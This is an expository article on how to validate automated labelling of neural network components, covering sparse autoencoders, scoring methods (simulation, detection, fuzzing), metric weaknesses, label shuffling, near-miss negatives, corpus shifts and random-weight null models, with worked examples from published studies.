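# Control conditions for validating automated labelling of neural network components

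## How automated labelling works and what a control has to rule out

Automated labelling, often called automated interpretability, describes the inner parts of a neural network in words without a person having to inspect each one. A language model reads passages of text on which a part is active and writes a short description of what they have in common, such as "legal terms and court case references". A language model then uses the description to predict where that part will be active in other text, and better predictions give the description a higher score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). It remains the basis of most attempts to measure how interpretable a network's parts are, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

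Safety is part of the motive for automated labelling. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of its work, gives the eventual aim as detecting alignment and safety problems before and after a model's deployment. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mention the more ambitious aim of listing everything a model represents, which could be used to guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. Both aims require true labels and a score that is high only when the labels are true. However, the pipeline can return high scores even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers guard against such false successes with control conditions, in which they rerun the pipeline with one part changed so that a known result should follow, and check whether it does.

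### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron produces one of these numbers. A component is any part of the network that one can label, whether a neuron, an attention head (which moves information between tokens) or a direction in the space of activations.

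OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. A little over 1,000 of the labels, about one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the average score in layer 10 was 0.147.

One likely reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active in several unrelated contexts, so no short label fits. Cunningham and colleagues trace this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere. The network benefits from this arrangement only if few features are present at once.

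If that is right, the thing to label is a direction, and somebody has to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for doing so. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

c = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The matrix E is the encoder, b is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. The number cᵢ is how active latent i is on this token, and dᵢ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds back in proportion to cᵢ. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following quantity small:

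‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by α, that raises the loss for every active latent. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions long and the coefficients small. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active latents directly instead of using a penalty. The ones that van der Ben and colleagues tested allow an average of 160 per token.

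Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations from few features, but this formula has no term for whether those features correspond to anything a person would recognise. Researchers usually use label scores to test that, so claims that the features are interpretable depend heavily on those scores.

The dictionaries soon became too large for people to go through by hand. Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries typically had about a thousand latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of 16,000 to 262,000. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model, they used one of 131,000 latents at each of 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in total. At a minute per latent, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 46 years to go through them all.

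### One latent through the pipeline

Suppose one of those latents is active on words like "cups" and "teaspoon" in recipes, but nobody knows this yet. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues first runs the network over ten million tokens of web text and records the value of every latent at every token.

Some latents are active too rarely to label. In the 131,000-latent dictionary, about 30% were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample and 15% were never active. Cunningham and colleagues skip any latent with too few usable passages. An average score therefore covers only the latents that were active often enough to label, which matters when comparing two dictionaries that exclude different shares of their latents.

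The next step is to select passages for the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues show it 40 passages of 32 tokens each. These can be the passages on which the latent is most active or a sample from its whole range of activation, and the choice changes the label. For one real latent, the top passages led to a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range led to a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the label's score for picking out active passages rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The latent apparently responded to the spelling as much as the concept. For another latent, the top passages led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a muddled label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

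The explainer, here Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives each passage with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. Its prompt instructs it to describe the common pattern briefly. For the recipe latent, it might output "units of measurement in recipes".

That label then goes to the scorer, a language model that predicts the latent's activity from the label alone. To compare settings, Paulo and colleagues scored labels for more than 500 latents. They tested each label on 100 passages where the latent was active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it was not. With their standard prompt, the median label scored about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

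Average simulation scores are more stable than the scores of individual latents. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled and scored latents of the small open model Pythia-160M on four bodies of text, and the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71. But when they drew new passages from the same text, the ten best-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. A control that compares averages can therefore support a claim about a dictionary as a whole, though it gives much less assurance about any one label in it.

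### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts, for every token, how active the component is. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones s, taken over all tokens of all test passages together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. The correlation is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for an uninformative one. For example, the recipe latent's true activations on the seven words of "Add two cups of flour and stir" might be 0, 2, 9, 1, 0, 0, 0. Given the label "units of measurement in recipes", a scorer might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, for a correlation of 0.97. Given the vaguer label "words about cooking", it might predict 3, 0, 6, 0, 8, 0, 8, and the correlation falls to 0.15. Doubling all the predictions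 would not change the correlation, because it depends only on their pattern.

A component that is rarely active may not activate in a random sample of text, so researchers usually mix random passages with ones where its activation is very high. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each, with 64 tokens per passage, for a total of 640 tokens per latent. They concede that this mixture makes the active tokens easier to spot, and scores were significantly lower on random passages alone.

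Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to produce a number for each token. Paulo and colleagues proposed methods that need less, in which the scorer gives one verdict per passage. They reason that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so a label should mainly separate active passages from inactive ones.

In detection, the scorer sees the label and a handful of plain passages and picks out those on which the latent should be active. Given "half a teaspoon of salt", "simmer with two tablespoons of vinegar", "the committee will vote on Thursday", "her grandmother wrote the recipe down" and "a cup of coffee went cold on the desk", it might pick the first two and the last. If the latent is in fact active only on the first two, the scorer has found both active passages and rejected two of the three inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

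½ × (2/2 + 2/3) = 0.83

Some researchers instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on either measure.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. "Add two *cups* of flour and stir" is marked correctly. "Whisk the *eggs* with a pinch of salt" is marked wrongly, although detection would count the same passage as active because of "pinch". Designers can choose where to place the wrong marks. In its first account of the method, in July 2024, the research group EleutherAI placed them on inactive tokens within active passages. The public runs examined in Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) place them in passages where the latent is not active at all.

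Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents with Llama at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

The three methods measure slightly different things. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and only 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a label for web addresses that contain query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to judge whether the marks lay on a link, and 0.19 on simulation, where it had to identify which part of the link activated the latent. Another label, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing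 and 0.43 on detection, since such verbs appear in almost any passage.

A label can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many inactive passages as well as every active one. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". A test penalises the broad label only if some of the test's inactive passages contain "stop", and very few randomly drawn passages will.

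### Negative controls, positive controls and null models

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported a well-known negative control in brain research in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then applied a standard analysis, which divides the image into small cubes called voxels and tests each one for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

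This happened because a threshold of one in a thousand, applied 8,064 times, lets through about eight voxels by chance. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained, even at a very lenient threshold. Statisticians had long known about this problem, and the software packages included the correction. Yet in the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* had not used it. The salmon made the problem hard to dismiss because a dead fish could not have been thinking about the photographs.

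In a negative control, the researcher runs the whole pipeline on a case set up so that the thing it is meant to find is certain to be absent, so the pipeline should fail. If it succeeds, its successes elsewhere are much weaker evidence.

A negative control should be paired with a positive control, because a scanner that was switched off would have passed the salmon test. In a positive control, the right answer is known and present, and the pipeline should find it. In brain imaging, one could scan a person who is tapping a finger and expect a signal from the motor cortex. In automated labelling, one would build a component with a known function and check whether the explainer describes it correctly.

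For a neural network, the counterpart of the dead fish is a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a null model should preserve the network's architecture while disrupting the specific mechanism the researcher wants to explain. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only some layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a checkpoint from early in training. These controls test different things. A network with random middle layers but intact token embeddings (the input vectors that represent each token) shows how much of a result was already present in the embeddings. A fully random network shows how much comes from the text and the architecture alone.

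The salmon's active voxels arose by chance, and correcting for multiple comparisons removed them. The analogy is limited because an average label score over hundreds of latents is seldom due to chance. The score can be well above guessing and the same on every repetition, yet still not support the conclusion people draw from it. It should therefore be compared with the null model's score, and a formal statistical test can put an error rate on the difference.

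### Four claims behind one score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. This can happen in automated labelling because researchers can take a good label score as evidence for at least four claims.

The most modest claim about a label is that it predicts when the component is active. Scoring is meant to measure this, but a scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label, for example because the way the passages were cut reveals the answer. Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about a label only under two conditions. First, the score must beat every rule on a list fixed in advance, where each rule uses only information about how the test items were built. Second, the scorer must no longer beat those rules when it is given another component's label.

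A stronger claim is that the network learned the structure the label describes. An accurate label doesn't establish this, because text has structure before any network processes it. Words recur, and recipes resemble one another. Readers may take the label "units of measurement in recipes" to mean that the network learned such a concept in training, even if the label describes the text more than anything the network acquired.

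People who build SAEs usually want to claim that their decomposition found structure that arbitrary directions would have missed. This does not follow from the claim about learning, because a trained network could have so much learned structure that almost any direction through its activations would get a decent label. The SAE would then deserve little credit. Cunningham and colleagues observed that accuracy declined smoothly as they demanded more sparsity, with no natural stopping point, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

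Finally, people take a label to state what the component causes. None of the three scoring methods tests this, because all of them compare the label with activations, not with the network's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the label "active on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes an observational reading of a label, on which the neuron is active on all and only the text that mentions a concept, from an interventional reading, on which the neuron carries that concept's causal influence. A component can also have an identifiable effect even when its label scores poorly. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation,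 but a label describing the input text it responds to had a detection score of only 0.6.

Each claim calls for a control that empties a different part of the pipeline.

| Claim | Part to replace | What stays the same | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label predicts activity | The label: use another component's label, or none | Test passages and scorer | The score barely drops |
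| Training produced the structure | The network's weights: use random ones | Architecture, text, SAE recipe, explainer and scorer | Labels for the random network score about as well |
| This decomposition found it | The dictionary: use random directions, or an SAE with parts held at random values | The trained network, text, explainer and scorer | Arbitrary directions score about as well |
| The component causes what the label describes | The component under intervention: change another one, or a random direction, by an equal amount | The label and the measure of change in the output | The output changes in the same way |

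The last row applies to a different kind of scoring, in which the researcher changes the component and checks the label against the effect on the output.

Changing exactly one part is difficult. Random weights produce different activations, so the researcher has to train a new SAE on them, and the dictionary changes along with the network. The new latents may be active more or less often than the old ones, so a different share of them drops out before scoring. The explainer then sees different passages, which may be easier or harder to summarise. The average scores for the two networks can be close because the labels are equally uninformative or because these differences cancel out. A low score is also ambiguous, because a weak explainer fails on both real concepts and noise. Only a positive control can separate those cases.

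## Scores that wrong labels can earn

The easiest controls to run change only the scoring, not the network or its activations. A researcher can swap the label for another component's, pick harder test passages or use a different formula. Each change has a predictable result. For example, a label deliberately made too broad should lose points, and another component's label should do no better than guessing. If the score stays high anyway, the scoring method can give wrong labels high scores.

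### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) present a framework, NeuronEval, that treats most existing ways of scoring a label as comparisons of two lists. The activation vector a records how active the component is on each test input. The concept vector c records whether the concept described by the label is present in each of those inputs. Its entries can come from a labelled dataset, human raters or a language model such as the pipeline's scorer. Many metrics first convert both lists to ones and zeros. An entry of a becomes 1 if it is among the highest activations, say the top 5%, and an entry of c becomes 1 if the concept is more likely present than not.

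Let |a| and |c| be the number of ones in each list, and a·c the number of inputs where both have a one. Three common metrics are then:

recall = a·c / |a|

precision = a·c / |c|

IoU = a·c / (|a| + |c| − a·c)

Recall is the share of inputs activating the component that fit the label. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the component. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that do both, divided by the number that do at least one. These definitions treat the component's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Some papers do the opposite, which swaps the names "recall" and "precision".

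Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on pets. Its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The label "pet" has the same concept vector, while "animal" has six ones and "dog" has two.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
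| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" gets a perfect recall score because recall ignores the three pictures on which the neuron is inactive. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect precision scores because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. Only with IoU does "pet" score higher than every other label. The weakness of recall matters because researchers are measuring recall when they show people a component's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits, which Oikarinen and colleagues think may be the most common way to evaluate a label.

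The researchers turned the example into two tests for any metric. Both start from a component and the concept that describes it best. The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 in the concept vector to a 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s as before, which imitates a label that is too broad. The researchers then recompute the score. A metric passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of components in both tests.

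The tests covered real components of image and language models, and simulated components that match a concept perfectly. The simulated components ranged from active on half of all inputs to active on one in 10,000. Five of the 18 metrics passed.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Fail the Missing Labels Test, so favour narrow labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, difference in mean activation |
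| Fail the Extra Labels Test, so favour broad labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, and Pearson or Spearman correlation on a mix of top and random inputs |
| Fail both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |
| Unclear | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse area under the precision-recall curve |

The F1-score combines precision and recall into one number and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. "Inverse" metrics treat the concept as the truth and the activity as the prediction.

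Most of the failures occur because components are active on few inputs, and some metrics barely register mistakes on the inactive majority. Take a component that is active on a share p of inputs and has a perfect label. After the Extra Labels Test doubles the label's reach, the label still fits every active input, but it also fits a share p/(1 − p) of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore:

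½ × (1 + 1 − p/(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(2(1 − p))

For a component that is active on 1% of inputs, this comes to 0.995, even though the component is inactive on half of the inputs that now fit the label. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 no matter how rarely the component is active.

Detection and fuzzing scores are usually balanced accuracies or AUROCs, so most label scores for SAEs have this weakness. With unlimited test data, the small fall in balanced accuracy would be enough to rank the right label first. But Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 inactive passages, and on that many the doubled label would make about one extra mistake.

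The tests seem to exaggerate how often the failing metrics miss overly broad labels. Adding labels in random places only crudely imitates a broad concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 neurons of an image classifier, using real broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Balanced accuracy detected none of the random expansions but 65% of the real ones, and AUROC's detection rate rose from 17% to 52%. Both metrics still failed, and the researchers call the two sets of results essentially identical, but the difference between missing every broad label and missing about a third of them is large in practice.

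A metric must pass both tests, but passing does not make it good. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it depends on a component's average activation, which has no functional importance because the next layer can compensate for it. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, cosine similarity lost more than 90% of its ability to identify the right concepts. Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average first, was unaffected.

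### What a balanced test hides

Suppose a scorer is given a label and accepts 90% of the passages on which a latent is active and 10% of those on which it is inactive. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, it classifies 180 of the 200 passages correctly, an accuracy of 90%.

If the latent is active on 1% of ordinary passages, the same scorer run on 10,000 of them accepts 90 of the 100 active passages and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 accepted passages, or about 8%, are active. The scorer's error rates have not changed, but inactive passages are now far more common, so the correlation between its verdicts and the latent's activity drops from 0.80 on the balanced test to 0.26. Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data. At 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred accepted passages would be active.

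Researchers can calculate this without a new test. If p is the share of passages on which the latent is active, H the scorer's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, then:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The pipeline already records p when it collects activations. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise note that a test may contain extra active inputs as long as the calculation corrects for them.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate F, which a small test measures poorly. If a scorer makes no false alarms on 100 inactive passages, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, with a hit rate of 90% and a latent that is active on 1% of passages, fewer than a quarter of the accepted passages would activate the latent. A balanced score helps distinguish a good label from a hopeless one, but it is a poor guide to how well the label would predict activity in ordinary text.

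Simulation scores have a similar problem when the test mixes a component's top passages with random ones. Pearson correlation passes the Extra Labels Test on a uniform sample of inputs but fails it on this mixture. For an ideal component that is active on 1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs the label covers lowered the rescaled correlation by 0.148 on a uniform sample and by 0.003 on the mixture. The top half of the mixture contains only inputs that the broader label gets right, and the random half is too small to contain many that it gets wrong.

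With this mixture, a scorer can also earn credit just by telling the two kinds of passage apart. Chen tested this on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had labelled. GPT-4's token-by-token predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. A predictor that gave every token its passage's true average activation reached 0.288. A rule that used neither the label nor the text reached 0.227 by treating the first five passages in the file as the top ones, which they were.

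Using only random passages removes this advantage, but a latent that is active on one token in a thousand would be inactive in about half of all 640-token samples. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expected small random samples to give scores that are too low. SAE latents did score lower on random passages, but they still outscored alternatives such as principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), especially in early layers. The mixture had therefore inflated the scores but had not created the SAEs' lead. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the random-only comparison is, if anything, unfair to SAE latents, because they are active less often than the alternatives.

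### Missing, swapped and generic labels

The most drastic change to a label is to remove it. Chen did this for fuzzing, using stored results from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents and their labels. The software that produced these results marked only the more strongly active tokens in genuine examples. In false examples, it marked a fixed number of tokens, calculated from all the active ones. False examples therefore had more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in genuine examples.

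A rule that only counted the marks in each example, and was given the number in the false examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 latents of GPT-2, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen then settled on a version of the rule that did not need that number before testing it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of results for a Gemma model, it was unclear which did better.

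The published scores did not necessarily come from counting marks. Chen found no sign that either language model used the count, and scores from one of them, Llama, did not change when the marks no longer revealed the answer. The risk is greater for a scorer that learns from such data. In a related experiment on simulation, a small model trained on the stored passages without labels reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels.

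Shuffling the labels, so that each component is scored with another's label, shows whether the scorer relies on the label. Paulo and colleagues found a median score of 0.51 for shuffled labels on both detection and fuzzing, while real labels scored about 0.75. They also used shuffled labels to check a score based on a latent's effect on the output. Chen ran the same control on simulation, cutting passages at random places so that a token's position revealed nothing. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

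These results show that the scorers would not have done as well with just any label. Shuffling would also expose a set of labels so vague that they are interchangeable. However, the test is easy to pass, because a shuffled label is usually about an entirely different subject. Suppose the recipe latent from earlier, which is active on words like "cups" and "teaspoon", is wrongly labelled "food and cooking". This label easily beats a shuffled one such as "legal terms". If 2% of random passages concern food, it also gets a balanced accuracy of 0.99. But if the latent is active on 0.1% of passages, only about one in twenty of the passages that fit the label would activate it.

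Another option is a generic label that could describe any text. Paulo and colleagues built one into surprisal scoring. A language model reads a passage twice, once after the real label and once after the label "Various unrelated sentences". The method measures how much easier the real label makes the passage to predict, and checks whether the gain is larger for passages that activate the component than for those that don't. Comparing against the generic label prevents a passage from raising the real label's score just because it is easy to predict. Even with this control, surprisal scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings of the labels, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

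The score a generic label can get depends on the metric. If a label fits every passage and the scorer applies it literally, the scorer accepts them all, which gives perfect recall but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. In practice, scorers do not apply labels literally, so such a label can do better on detection. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that is active on phrases like "said in a statement". Its label mentions speech attribution, prepositional phrases and "formal contextual markers". Almost every English passage contains a prepositional phrase, yet the label scored 0.84 on detection. The scorer probably relied mostly on the part about speech attribution, but the score applies to the whole label.

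### Similar latents and near misses

A stricter version of shuffling gives a component the label of a closely related one. Large dictionaries contain many groups of closely related latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how one latent for San Francisco in a dictionary of one million became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. A label that fits all eleven equally well describes the group rather than any one latent.

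The same paper looked at five latents with different labels about coffee. For each label, the researchers chose words that matched what was specific to it, then measured how active all five latents were on those words. All five were active on every group of words, and none was clearly more active on the words chosen for its own label, so the labels had not captured what distinguished the latents.

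*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a check that needs no test passages. It compares the decoder directions of 2,000 latents from a Llama model with the meanings of their labels, on the principle that latents pointing in very different directions should not have nearly identical labels. Labels from Neuronpedia tended to be broader than those from the paper's own explainer. The check can find labels that are too alike, but it cannot show whether a distinctive label is correct. An explainer could score well by adding invented details to its labels.

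Testing a label's details requires near misses, passages that resemble the active ones but do not activate the latent. For the earlier latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a near miss would be a passage with "stop" in another context. Random sampling seldom produces such passages. Paulo and colleagues suggested looking for them among passages that activate a latent with a similar decoder direction.

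Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this comparison on eight language models. For each of 100 randomly chosen latents per model, one language model wrote a label and another scored it twice, once against random inactive passages and once against inactive passages where a similar latent was active. For their standard SAEs, the average AUROC across the eight models fell from 0.79 with the random passages to 0.68 with the others, a loss of about two fifths of the margin over guessing.

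The near misses also eliminated Gemma-2-9B's lead over the much older and smaller GPT-2. With random negatives, Gemma's labels scored 0.833 and GPT-2's scored 0.753. With near misses, they scored 0.675 and 0.677. The lead disappeared again when Delisle and Tan swapped the labelling and scoring models. A researcher who used only random passages would have concluded that Gemma's latents had better labels, but most of that advantage seems to have come from identifying the general subject.

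A label can score low on near misses because of a defect in the SAE. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one such defect, absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive when a more specific latent is active. For example, a latent for mathematics may be inactive on a passage about algebra because an algebra latent is active there instead. If the two latents have similar directions, that passage becomes a near miss, and the label "mathematics" loses points because it fits a passage on which its latent is inactive. The error can be attributed either to the label, which omits the exception, or to the SAE, which creates it. In both cases the low score is a useful warning, because anyone who uses this latent to monitor for mathematics will miss some of it.

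Near misses are also much more common in such a test than in ordinary text, so the score does not measure how often the label would be wrong in everyday use. Scores on the random passages, corrected for how rare the latent is, give a better estimate.

Fuzzing can include token-level near misses. In *Kronecker Factorization*, a quarter of the examples are passages where the latent is active but the marks are on the wrong tokens. Another quarter are inactive passages with random marks, and the remaining half are correctly marked. A scorer that recognises only the subject of a passage will wrongly accept the active passages with misplaced marks. The vague label about speech and prepositional phrases scored 0.76 on this test.

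Harder negatives have not become standard. *DECODE* (2026), a method for diagnosing why automated labels fail, still uses detection and fuzzing scores that compare active examples with randomly sampled inactive ones.

### The same component on other text

The controls so far can all use test passages from the same body of text that produced the label, so a label may pass them and still be wrong about other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the model's final layer, treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated it most.

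The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and coats. Each list on its own would have suggested a different, convincing label for the neuron.

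To check how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The random sets were a negative control on the annotators, who did see patterns in some of them, but not nearly often enough to explain the other two figures. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

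Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Within a region, nearby sentences have similar meanings, so the top ten sentences will have something in common whether or not the direction represents anything. Some patterns extended across collections. For 27% of the word-neuron pairs they examined in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value rose. The figure was 7.4% for the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections together.

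Another reason, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest, is that the annotators saw only the top sentences and so were measuring recall. Including weaker and inactive examples would expose some false labels. For instance, if many questions about songs left neuron 221 inactive, the label "questions about the meaning of songs" would lose points. But if the neuron did separate those questions from everything else on Quora, the label would pass any test made from Quora text, and only other text could show that it was incomplete.

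For SAE latents, van der Ben and colleagues compared four bodies of text: two general collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia and computer code. They measured the average scores and the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. A share of 1 means that every latent kept its score, and 0 means that the scores had no stable component. For Pythia-160M, the share was 0.03 for simulation and 0.15 for detection.

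Some latents respond only to code, so a latent's score may legitimately differ between code and Wikipedia. That cannot explain why the ten best latents on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than expected by chance, since both are general web text. However, stability was no better when van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages from the same corpus, at about zero for simulation and 0.18 for detection. Much of the apparent effect of changing the text may therefore be noise from testing each label on a few passages, so the low overlap does not show that the labels were tied to one corpus. Rewording the labels made little difference by comparison, with stability above 0.8 for both scores.

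Researchers who test labels on a new corpus also need a control that scores the same labels on a second sample from the original corpus. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) includes this control. It also has the scorer judge the first sample again, to measure how much the verdicts vary on identical passages, and scores each latent with another latent's label, to measure what score a wrong label earns. If scores change no more on the new corpus than on the second sample from the original, the experiment has not shown that the component means something different in the new corpus.

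## Comparison with randomly initialised networks

A label can pass every scoring control and still describe something the network never learned. To check for this, researchers rerun the whole pipeline on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

### Origins in image classification

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) used random weights to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's classification. Researchers often judged such maps by eye, but Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

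Their test computes a map for the trained network, replaces the weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the method explains the network, the map should change. They randomised the weights all at once, in a cascade from the output layer down to the input, and one layer at a time.

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how strongly each input affects the output. For a network that computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If x₂ is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, the second entry is zero whatever the weight is. The outline of the digit therefore stays visible in the map even when the weights are random.

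The gradient and GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. A viewer could still make out a bird in the map after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the map's rank correlation with the original, taking signs into account, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

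Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could determine the result. In a standard picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network may respond to it, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights it. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the saliency maps for a trained network and a randomly initialised one ought to differ. In one task, they put pairs of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the network, but they worry that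 the test may be too weak to rank methods, because both methods they tried pass it on suitable tasks.

Other critics questioned the procedure. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising from the output down, which leaves the learned lower layers in place until the end. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised and stayed there, so randomising the remaining layers added little. The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

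Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies to label scores. If a trained and a random network get similar scores, the scoring may be insensitive to the network. But both networks may also contain components that respond to simple things, such as single words. In that case the random network's labels are accurate, and the only mistake would be to attribute them to training.

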